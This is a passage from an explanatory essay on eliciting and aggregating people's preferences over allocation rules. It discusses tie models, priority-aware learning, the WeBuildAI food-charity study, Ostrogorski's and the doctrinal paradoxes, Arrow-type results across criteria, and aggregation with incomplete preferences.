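The second term always pulls the estimate towards zero. Its size can't exceed $\ln\big((1+\theta^2)/2\theta\big)$, which is 0.22 when $\theta$ is 2. But weak preferences lose the largest share of their strength. When $\theta$ is 5, forced answers shrink a very small gap by about 44 percent.

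Liu and colleagues corrected for this bias when they trained a language model on people's choices between replies. Two other language models, used as judges, picked the corrected version in 56 and 54 percent of the comparisons they could decide. In a further experiment on ties, language models also supplied the labels, because data with ties marked by people is scarce. The assumption of equal probability is also doubtful for moral choices, since people who tossed a coin in the kidney experiment seemed to lean towards the more popular patient.

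Tie models, like other random-utility models, use only the gap between two scores, so they cannot represent conflict in Flanigan and Si's sense. Suppose that in each of two pairs of patients, the evidence for one patient exceeds the evidence for the other by 0.15. With thresholds of 0.25, a person is in conflict over the pair whose evidence totals 0.75 but has a preference in the pair whose evidence totals 0.35. A tie model gives both pairs the same chance of a tie.

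### Asking for the criteria

An analyst could also ask people what their criteria are. Flanigan and Si call their proposal priority-aware learning, and it could work like this:

1. The person describes in words how the rule should and should not behave.
2. The analyst turns each criterion into a function that scores whole rules.
3. The person answers pairwise questions. The analyst uses the functions to work out how strongly each criterion favours each option, so every answer limits the possible weights.
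4. The analyst picks each new question to narrow the remaining range of weights as much as possible.
5. The person explains some of the answers. If an explanation reveals a new criterion, the analyst adds it and reinterprets the earlier answers.

Suppose someone judges the rules for Ana and Ben by two criteria. One is the proportionality criterion from the earlier example, which favours Ana by an average of 0.20 for each good. The other is need, which favours Ben by 0.5 for each good. If the person chooses Ana for the first good, and we ignore noise and indecision, the weight *w* on proportionality must satisfy

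$$0.20\,w > 0.5\,(1 - w)$$

so *w* is more than 0.71. With any such weight, the best rule gives Ana and Ben one good each. A learner that assumed separable criteria would again give Ana both.

The weights can be approximate. Flanigan and Si prove that if the total error in the weights is at most $\epsilon$, the regret of the resulting rule is at most $2\epsilon$. The procedure can't find the weights of criteria that cancel out of local answers, so for those the analyst would still have to ask about whole rules or state the background. Flanigan and Si have not tried the procedure on people.

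### Criteria that people don't mention

People may not be able to list everything they care about. Flanigan and Si reply that the most important criteria probably come to mind most readily, so the list should cover most of the total weight. If so, omissions do limited damage. For example, if the analyst misses a criterion with a weight of 0.05 but gets the others in the right proportions, the recommended rule scores at most 0.05 below the best one, because no two rules differ by more than 1 on the missing criterion.

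The other proportions may be hard to get right, however. If patients who have waited longest also tend to be the most urgent cases, a learner that includes only urgency will attribute some of the influence of waiting time to it. People also do not always mention what matters most. A committee member might never bring up equal treatment because she takes it for granted, and local answers might not reveal the omission.

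Prompts can help. In their kidney interviews, Keswani and colleagues began with open questions about which features should count, then listed further features one by one. But a list can suggest criteria that people didn't already have, especially if they form their preferences while answering. An analyst could check for this by asking people to explain a later choice and seeing whether they use those criteria without a prompt.

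### Turning words into functions

Even a complete list of criteria has to be translated into mathematics. Flanigan and Si express "save as many people as possible" as the share of cases in which the rule spares the larger group. They point out that it could also be a yes-or-no test, which a rule passes only if it always spares the larger group. A rule that does so in 99 cases out of 100 scores 0.99 on the first version and 0 on the second. Neither score depends on whether the exception led to one extra death or a thousand.

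Flanigan and Si doubt that people have exact scores for so many rules, so they see no need to recover them. They suggest that the learner stay uncertain about the translation and ask further questions when the uncertainty affects the decision. This seems reasonable for the example above, since the analyst could describe the two versions and ask which is closer. This approach is harder to use when the person has never thought about the difference.

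*Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence of how well other people can interpret such statements. The researchers used a 2020 survey on energy policy in the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policy options, and 876 of them gave a total of 3,229 reasons for their choices. The researchers tried to estimate how each participant ranked five values, including cost-effectiveness, nature and self-determination.

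One method used only the points. It linked each option to the values that participants often mentioned in support of it, then gave those values the option's points. But people had mentioned cost-effectiveness in support of all six options, so cost-effectiveness received the full 100 points from every participant and always came first or tied for first. A better method gave priority to the reasons. For example, if someone supported an option because of self-determination and didn't mention cost-effectiveness, the method could remove that person's link between the option and cost-effectiveness.

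Two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a method that combined choices and reasons matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as the method that used only the points. Using the reasons alone worked nearly as well. This supports asking people to explain their choices, although the evaluators, as outsiders, could also have misread the participants.

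Interpreting the reasons was difficult. The evaluators answered "I do not know" in 281 of 1,047 judgements, and when both gave a verdict on the same pair, they agreed only 45 percent of the time. A language model trained to recognise the five values in the texts scored 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect. Liscio and colleagues also tested a method for choosing whom to ask for clarification, starting with the participants whose choices and reasons conflicted most, but it did no better than choosing at random.

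These were only labels for values, whereas Flanigan and Si's proposal requires functions that score whole rules, which are harder to get right. Liscio and colleagues also assume that everyone can rank the five values completely, though they acknowledge that some people may find them incomparable.

### Learning how a feature counts

An analyst can avoid some of the translation by learning the shape of each function from people's answers. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, assume that a person first simplifies each feature and then combines the results. For instance, someone might care whether a patient has any dependents but not how many. If $h_i$ is the function that simplifies feature *i*, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns a gap in scores into a probability, the basic model is

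$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\left(\sum_i \big[h_i(x_i) - h_i(y_i)\big]\right)$$

A standard model multiplies each feature by a weight, so three dependents count three times as much as one. Here, $h_i$ can jump at one dependent and stay flat afterwards. A more flexible version lets the value of one feature change how another counts.

Cousins and colleagues fitted these models separately to each of 55 participants from the two kidney studies by Boerstler and colleagues. One participant appeared to consider years of life gained only when a patient had no dependents. Such a rule breaks the independence condition that the weighing view's weighted sums rely on, because the number of dependents affects how much a year of life counts. The new model predicted 78 percent of this participant's choices, compared with 76 percent for a standard weighted model.

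Across all participants, the new models predicted about 90 percent of choices in both studies, and the standard model predicted 90 and 89 percent. The new models had a clearer advantage on simulated people who followed simple rules of thumb, predicting 89 percent of choices compared with the standard model's 85. Since the models did almost equally well on real people, we can't tell from their accuracy which one describes how those people think. Cousins and colleagues say user studies still need to test whether people understand and trust the learned models.

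The models also leave out conflict, since each patient still gets a single score. This approach could improve the functions in priority-aware learning, but it doesn't replace the separate tallies or an undecided option.

### A food charity tries both methods

In an early project, *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let people state their own rules and compare them with what an algorithm had learned from their choices. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that matches donated food with organisations that need it. Staff often chose recipients for convenience, and 20 percent of the recipient organisations received 70 percent of the donations. Distributing food more equally could mean longer drives for volunteers.

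The initial group of 23 participants included staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should receive a donation. The questions described the organisations by up to eight factors, such as travel time, poverty rate and number of clients. Two of the factors were the time since the organisation's last donation and the number it had received in the past three months. Because these two summarised past donations, someone who wanted to spread donations evenly could express that in an answer about a single donation.

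Participants who continued then wrote their own scoring rule by giving points to each factor, and tested it on a few new pairs. Thirteen participants also answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned models. Finally, Lee and colleagues showed 15 people their two models without revealing which was which, and asked which better represented their beliefs. Ten picked the learned model and five picked the rule they had written.

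Fourteen participants answered 50 new questions. The learned models matched an average of 83 percent of their answers, and the written rules matched 78 percent. This comparison slightly favours the learned models, because many participants had updated their models after writing their rules. For two participants, the written rule did far better than the learned model, matching 80 percent of answers rather than 56 for one and 88 percent rather than 68 for the other.

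Writing a rule helped some people settle what they thought. Volunteer V1 had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones. When she wrote her rule, she decided that size should not matter, then used new pairwise questions to check whether she could apply this rule consistently. An "undecided" option would have recorded her doubt but might not have led her to resolve it.

R2, the manager of a shelter and food pantry, chose his written rule over the learned model, even though the rule matched only 76 percent of his answers and the model matched 90 percent. He thought policy should follow from principles and did not trust his own case-by-case answers. Researchers who judge a model by how well it predicts pairwise answers assume that those answers are a better guide to what a person wants than the person's written rule, and R2 disagreed.

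The format also affected what people paid attention to. Many participants found the pairwise questions emotional because they thought of real organisations, while V1 said writing scores felt "robotic". Neither reaction shows that one format is more accurate. Lee and colleagues let participants move back and forth between the two formats, so they could test a principle against specific cases and use it to question their reactions to those cases.

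## Aggregating people who are each divided

Even if R2 and V1 have each settled how donations should be shared, the food charity still needs a single rule, as does a hospital that has surveyed a whole committee. When each member judges by several criteria, an analyst has to combine both the criteria and the members' judgments. The order in which the analyst combines them can change which option wins.

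### Five people and three ways of counting

Suppose five committee members compare two rules, X and Y, by years of life, equal treatment and inclusion. All five weight the criteria equally, and whenever a criterion favours a rule, it does so by the same amount. The members disagree about which rule does better on a criterion, perhaps because they expect different effects or understand the criterion differently.

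| Member | Years of life | Equal treatment | Inclusion | Favoured by most of the member's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 4 | X | X | X | X |
| 5 | X | X | X | X |
| Majority of members | X, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 | X, 3 to 2 | Y, 3 to 2 |

If every member has to pick a rule and chooses the one that most of their criteria favor, Y wins by 3 to 2. If the analyst instead counts the members' views on each criterion separately, X wins by 3 to 2 on all three. Voting theorists call this pattern Ostrogorski's paradox.

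Members 1 to 3 may not have a preference. Each has evidence of 2/3 for Y and 1/3 for X, a difference of 1/3. In the model by Flanigan and Si, a member with a decisiveness threshold of 0.5 prefers a rule only if the difference is at least half of the total evidence, which is 1 here, so all three members are in conflict. If they can report this and abstain, X wins by 2 to 0. With a threshold of 0.25, they would prefer Y, and Y would win by 3 to 2 again. The winner changes when the threshold passes 1/3, although nobody's view of either rule has changed on any criterion.

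The result of a forced vote also depends on how undecided people choose. X already has two votes, so Y wins only if all three undecided members choose it. This happens 12.5 percent of the time if they toss coins, and about 30 percent of the time if each of them follows one criterion picked at random.

### Which count has the best claim

The forced vote is most justified if members 1 to 3 would endorse their choice of Y. They have then made the trade-off between the criteria themselves, and most of the committee prefers Y. An analyst who counted by criterion would be ignoring how these members weighed the criteria. But if each of the three is still torn between the criteria, a forced vote wrongly counts them as endorsing Y.

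Counting by criterion uses everyone's views, including those of undecided members, but ignores how much each criterion matters to each member. Suppose member 1 gives years of life a weight of only 0.02. Member 1's view on that criterion would still count as a full vote, and that vote would decide the criterion in favor of X.

Letting people abstain avoids inventing preferences for them, but it also discards their leanings. Suppose the committee had three copies each of members 1, 2 and 3, plus members 4 and 5. Y would win a forced vote by 9 to 2 and would win each criterion by 6 to 5, but with abstentions X would still win by 2 to 0. Abstentions also shift influence towards people who consider fewer criteria. In Flanigan and Si's model, someone who judges by a single criterion is never in conflict, so their vote counts unless they are indifferent.

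An analyst could instead add up the evidence. In the five-person example, members 1 to 3 each contribute 1/3 to X and 2/3 to Y, and the other two each contribute 1 to X, so X wins by 3 to 2. This method uses both weights and leanings, but it assumes that a given amount of evidence means the same for every member. The model's weights add up to 1 for each person, but that doesn't show that two people care equally about the decision, so treating their totals as equal is a choice about fairness.

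If members 1 to 3 really are internally conflicted, X has the stronger case, because it wins on every criterion and on total evidence, and nobody has a settled preference for Y. But the 2 to 0 margin overstates X's support. If the three do prefer Y, even weakly, the usual argument for majority rule favors Y.

### The doctrinal paradox

Courts face a similar choice when several judges decide a case together. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) gives the example of a defendant who is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant breached it.

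| | Was there a contract? | Was there a breach? | Is the defendant liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the court votes on the outcome, the defendant wins by 2 to 1. If it votes on each issue and applies the law to the results, the defendant loses. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox, and the idea goes back to their 1986 paper *Unpacking the Court*.

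The judges all accept the same legal test, so the answer follows once the court has settled the two issues. The hospital committee has no agreed test for turning its three criteria into a verdict. Even if its members accept that X wins on each criterion, some may care far more about one criterion than other members do. Counting by criterion is therefore easier to defend for a court, which also needs reasons that can guide later cases.

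*The One and the Many* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1993) proposed that judges take a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more and whether the issues are independent. But judges who know everyone's views can work out which method produces the outcome they want. In the five-person example, members who lean towards Y could support a forced vote for that reason. A hospital can reduce this problem by choosing its method before it collects any answers.

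### Overruling a unanimous group

In both examples, counting by criterion or issue overrules a majority, and it can also overrule everyone. *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational* (Nehring 2005) describes three judges who must award damages if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and thereby caused the harm. Each judge rejects a different point, so all three oppose damages. But each point has a 2 to 1 majority in favour, so a court that votes point by point awards damages.

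This violates the Pareto principle, which requires a group to respect any ranking that all its members share. The same thing can happen when the criteria have equal weight. Suppose three people compare rules X and Y on five criteria, A to E, and each prefers the rule that does better on at least three.

| Person | Criteria that favour X | Criteria that favour Y | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
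| 1 | A, B | C, D, E | Y |
| 2 | B, C | A, D, E | Y |
| 3 | A, C | B, D, E | Y |

X wins criteria A, B and C by 2 votes to 1, and Y wins D and E by 3 votes to 0. If the group chooses the option that wins the most criteria, it chooses X, although every member prefers Y.

Requiring larger majorities sometimes helps. In the case about damages, the court could accept a point only if more than two-thirds of the judges did. If all three points passed, fewer than a third of the judges would have rejected each one, so at least one judge must have accepted all three and favoured damages. But no such fix exists for the five criteria. Suppose a group adopts X if it wins at least *L* of *K* criteria, and let *q* be the average share of votes that X needs to win a criterion. If all members' votes count equally, respecting unanimity requires

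$$1 - \frac{1}{L} \;\le\; q \;\le\; \frac{1}{K - L + 1}$$

If *q* is too low, the group can adopt X when everyone opposes it, and if *q* is too high, the group can reject X when everyone favours it. When X must meet three of five criteria, *q* would have to be at least 2/3 and at most 1/3, so no value works. When X must meet two of three, both limits are 1/2, so simple majority voting works. In the five-person example, counting by criterion could therefore overrule a majority but never a unanimous committee.

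Nehring proves a more general result about yes-or-no decisions in which meeting another criterion never counts against an option. If there are at least five criteria and none is necessary or sufficient by itself, every method that decides each criterion separately will sometimes overrule a unanimous group, unless one person dictates. When some criteria are necessary or sufficient, a group can avoid this, but often only by giving someone a veto or letting one person settle a criterion alone.

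A group could decide the criteria together instead of separately. Nehring describes a method that picks the consistent set of conclusions whose least popular conclusion has the most support. It always respects unanimity, but it can produce strange side effects. Suppose seven judges decide a case where damages require both a duty of care and negligence. They reject duty by 4 to 3 and accept negligence by 4 to 3, so they refuse damages. Then two judges change their minds about duty, which now passes by 5 to 2. Most judges still oppose damages, so the method can't accept both points. It rejects negligence, although no judge has changed their mind about it.

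### When a unanimous verdict should bind

Nehring doubts that a group must always respect unanimity. Suppose two business partners consider an investment that pays back ten times its cost if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. One partner gives the events chances of 90 and 10 percent, and the other gives them 10 and 90 percent. Each partner therefore gives the investment a 9 percent chance of success, which is too low to justify the cost. But if they average their estimates for each event, they get a 50 percent chance for each and a 25 percent chance that the investment succeeds, which is enough to justify investing.

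If the partners are investing their own money, Nehring thinks the case for respecting their shared refusal is strong. But if they are trustees managing a child's money, their preferences have no weight of their own, and their opinions matter only as evidence about the two events. The partners agree on 9 percent only because each is pessimistic about a different event, and that coincidence is not evidence about either event. Nehring concludes that the trustees may reasonably invest. Oddly, either partner would be right to refuse as the only trustee, even with the same information.

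A hospital committee resembles the trustees because it decides on behalf of patients. If its members disagree about how many years of life a rule would yield, it makes sense to average their estimates before choosing a rule. The case for averaging first is weaker when they disagree about values, because how much inclusion matters compared with years of life is not a separate fact that each member has some evidence about. If every member weighs the two and favours Y, it is hard to see what the committee could know that its members don't.

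### One criterion that dominates

With three or more rules, the committee also faces Arrow's problem. In *Intradimensional Single-Peakedness and the Multidimensional Arrow Problem*, List lets each person rank the options separately on each criterion, which List calls a dimension. Five people with three criteria submit 15 rankings. If these can take any form, this is formally an election with 15 voters. By Arrow's theorem, any method that meets his other conditions then lets one person's ranking on one criterion determine the group's ranking.

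Ordinary elections can avoid this result if voters' preferences are single-peaked. Suppose a committee is choosing among three rules, which reserve 10, 30 or 50 percent of kidneys for older patients. The members' preferences are single-peaked if each has a favourite share and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Members can disagree about the best share, but nobody ranks 30 percent last. With preferences like these, majority voting does not produce cycles.

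The political theorist David Miller argued in 1992 that preferences often fail to be single-peaked because people merge several issues into one ranking. He suggested separating the issues first. List shows that if preferences are single-peaked within each criterion, no person has to be a dictator, but any method that meets the Pareto and independence conditions must still make one criterion dominant. That is, whenever everyone prefers one rule to another on that criterion, the group must rank the first rule higher, whatever the other criteria favour.

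Suppose the members agree completely on how the rules rank by each criterion. Their preferences are then single-peaked within each criterion, but the group still has three rankings, one for each criterion, that can conflict in any way. Arrow's theorem applies to these rankings as it would to three voters, so the group's overall ranking must always follow the same one. List proves that the overall ranking also follows this criterion when the members disagree about the others.

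A strict order of criteria meets the remaining conditions. The committee could take a majority vote on years of life, use equal treatment to break ties, and use inclusion to break any that are left. But with five members and no ties in their individual rankings, the vote on years of life would never be tied, so the other two criteria would have no effect.

List thinks such an order can be reasonable if people agree on which criteria are most important, but often they don't. He cites a 1987 study by Budge, Robertson and Hearl suggesting that political parties often compete more over which issues should have priority than over the best policy on each issue. A group could also decide on each criterion separately, but a hospital can't adopt one kidney rule for years of life and another for inclusion.

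Adding up the evidence avoids the result because it uses more than rankings. It compares gains across criteria and strength of feeling across people. List notes that neither comparison is enough alone. Even if every member of a committee had worked out their own precise weights, the committee would still have to decide how one member's total compares with another's.

### When only decided people count

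List assumes that each person can rank all the options on each criterion. Constanze Binder's *Plural identities and preference formation* instead studies a person whose identity has several parts, each of which may leave some options unranked. The results also apply to groups, with committee members who sometimes report being conflicted in place of the parts.

Suppose the committee follows any member who has a preference when all the others are undecided, as happens when undecided people abstain. The committee's preferences can then form a cycle, even with only two members and four rules, P, Q, R and S. Suppose one member prefers P to Q and R to S, the other prefers Q to R and S to P, and each is undecided about every other pair. The two members never disagree about any pair, yet the committee prefers P to Q, Q to R, R to S and S to P.

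Binder also proves a result for a weaker condition. Suppose that for each pair of rules there is at least one member whom the committee follows when everyone else is undecided. If the committee's preferences are always transitive and extra support never harms a rule, then the committee's preferences must always match those of one particular member. If that member can't choose between two rules, the committee can't either, even when all the other members agree.

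The committee can avoid these results if, whenever some member prefers P to Q and some member prefers Q to R, at least one member prefers P to R. The committee can then rank one rule above another if at least one member prefers the first and nobody prefers the second. In the example with the cycle, nobody prefers P to R, so the condition fails. An analyst who plans to let people abstain could check whether the condition holds before trusting the result.

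### Combining sets of utility functions

Multi-utility preferences offer another way to aggregate people with gaps in their rankings. The starting point is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. If every person and the group rank lotteries by expected utility, and the group respects the Pareto principle, then the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' functions. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend this to people who each have a set of utility functions. Under a technical condition, the Pareto principle holds exactly when each function in the group's set has the form

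$$u_0 = \sum_i \theta_i u_i + \gamma$$

Here $u_i$ is one function from person *i*'s set, the weight $\theta_i$ is not negative, and $\gamma$ is a constant that does not affect the ranking. The group's set doesn't have to include every combination of the members' functions. As Danan and colleagues point out, the group can have a complete ranking even when every member's ranking is incomplete.

Suppose a committee has two members who both accept the two utility functions from the earlier example. Neither member can rank "younger, younger" against the mixed rule, because one function favours years of life and puts the first higher, while the other favours inclusion and puts the second higher. A planner could keep only the function that favours years of life and announce that the committee prefers "younger, younger". This respects the Pareto principle, because that function agrees with every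 ranking the members share, but it resolves a conflict that both members left open.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, add a principle that forbids this. If no member regards one option as at least as good as another, the group must not either. In the example, the two rules are "younger, younger" and the mixed rule. Neither member regards either rule as at least as good as the other, so the committee must leave them unranked.

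They prove that their principle holds exactly when the group uses every combination of the members' functions. For each way of picking one function per member, the group's set must contain a weighted sum of the functions picked. The theorem assumes that all the members' functions agree on how to rank at least one pair of outcomes. The kidney example meets this condition because both functions rank "older, older" last. With the Pareto principle added, a group whose members all have the same set of functions must also have that set, apart from changes of scale.

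The new principle also applies when only some people are undecided. Suppose one of the two members accepts only the function that favours years of life, and so prefers "younger, younger", while the other remains undecided. The Pareto principle implies nothing here, since the members don't share a ranking. But neither member regards the mixed rule as at least as good as "younger, younger", so the committee can't regard it that way either. It may prefer "younger, younger" or leave the two rules unranked.

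In the five-person example, if members 1 to 3 are in conflict, nobody regards Y as at least as good as X. The new principle therefore rules out the result of the forced vote. Unlike a count with abstentions, it doesn't require the committee to prefer X. But it has a similar weakness, because one person who prefers X can stop the group from ranking Y higher even if a hundred undecided people lean towards Y.

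*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) discusses a condition that gives even more influence to a single undecided person. If one person can't compare two options and everyone else is indifferent between them, the group can't compare them either. This respects the person's conflict, and the others don't care which option the group chooses. Giving one person this much influence would be less attractive if the others had clear preferences.

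How much a group should respect these gaps depends on where they come from. Danan and colleagues give two reasons for using sets of utility functions. Some people may be truly indecisive, and others may have complete preferences that an analyst only partly knows. If a set is large because the survey was short, the analyst can ask more questions and drop the functions that don't fit the answers. If the analyst kept every combination instead, the gaps would reflect what the analyst doesn't know rather than conflicts within the members.

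### Whether errors cancel out

A hospital that surveys thousands of people might be able to ignore these problems if individual errors are independent, because they could then cancel out. Kornhauser and Sager explained in their 1986 article that if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, a larger panel is more likely to be right. If each judge is right 60 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98 percent of the time. But if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time.

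Suppose 40 percent of the people in a survey have a preference, and they favour X over Y by 55 to 45 percent. The other 60 percent are undecided but have to choose. The table shows how often Y would win.

| People surveyed | Undecided people toss coins | Undecided people choose Y with probability 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 78% |
| 10,000 | almost never | more than 99% |

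Coin tosses cancel out in a large survey, though they lower the measured support for X from 55 percent to 52. Surveying more people does not remove a shared bias, and it makes the wrong result more certain. In this example, Y becomes the likely winner if more than 53.3 percent of undecided people choose it.

Some habits for settling indecision can have effects that cancel out in one population but bias the combined result in another. Flanigan and Si simulated people who settled their indecision by favouring whoever resembled them, but they studied each person separately. If half of the undecided respondents are young and half are old, their choices between a younger and an older patient would roughly cancel out. If 70 percent are young, about 70 percent of the undecided answers would favour the younger patient. An analyst could correct for this by giving more weight to older respondents.

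Other shared biases are harder to correct because they affect the whole sample. For example, reweighting by age would not remove the effect of question format that Lemli and Landy found. Undecided people may also lean the same way, as they seemed to in the coin experiment by McElfresh and colleagues. That could reflect weak preferences that a survey should count, or a shared excuse for choosing.

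If nobody surveyed knows what the rule does in other cases, a criterion such as equality can drop out of everyone's answers. Surveying more people can't recover it either.

### Fairness to people and to criteria

The same mathematics applies to criteria and to people, but fairness is owed only to people. If the committee member decides that inclusion should only break ties, she might be mistaken, but she hasn't treated that criterion unfairly. If the committee used her vote only to break ties, she could reasonably complain. List similarly distinguishes a dominant criterion from a dictator, and allows that giving one criterion priority can be attractive.

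Equal votes are also easier to justify for people than for criteria, because an analyst can split a criterion into several but can't do the same to a person. For example, splitting inclusion into inclusion by age and inclusion by gender would give it two votes instead of one. An analyst who counts by criterion therefore has to defend the list of criteria as well as the method of counting, or give the parts of a split criterion the same total weight as the original.

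People can also say how they want their own criteria reconciled, and they can settle that question for themselves with an authority that no single member has to settle it for the group. Flanigan and Si suggest learning each person's criteria before combining preferences across people, so that everyone can see which criteria conflict and can agree to a compromise knowing what they would be giving up. When a group deliberates with the help of a language model, Flanigan and Si would use the model only to help people state their criteria, and would keep the result in a form that each participant can inspect and correct.

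Such a record would also distinguish members who abstain because they are indifferent from those who abstain because their criteria conflict, although their abstentions look the same in a vote. Indifferent members lose little whichever rule the group adopts, so the group can more easily follow other members' preferences. Members 1 to 3 in the five-person example are conflicted, and adopting X would go against two of the three criteria that each of them cares about. The committee might still be right to adopt X, but it should not take their abstentions as a sign that they don't mind.
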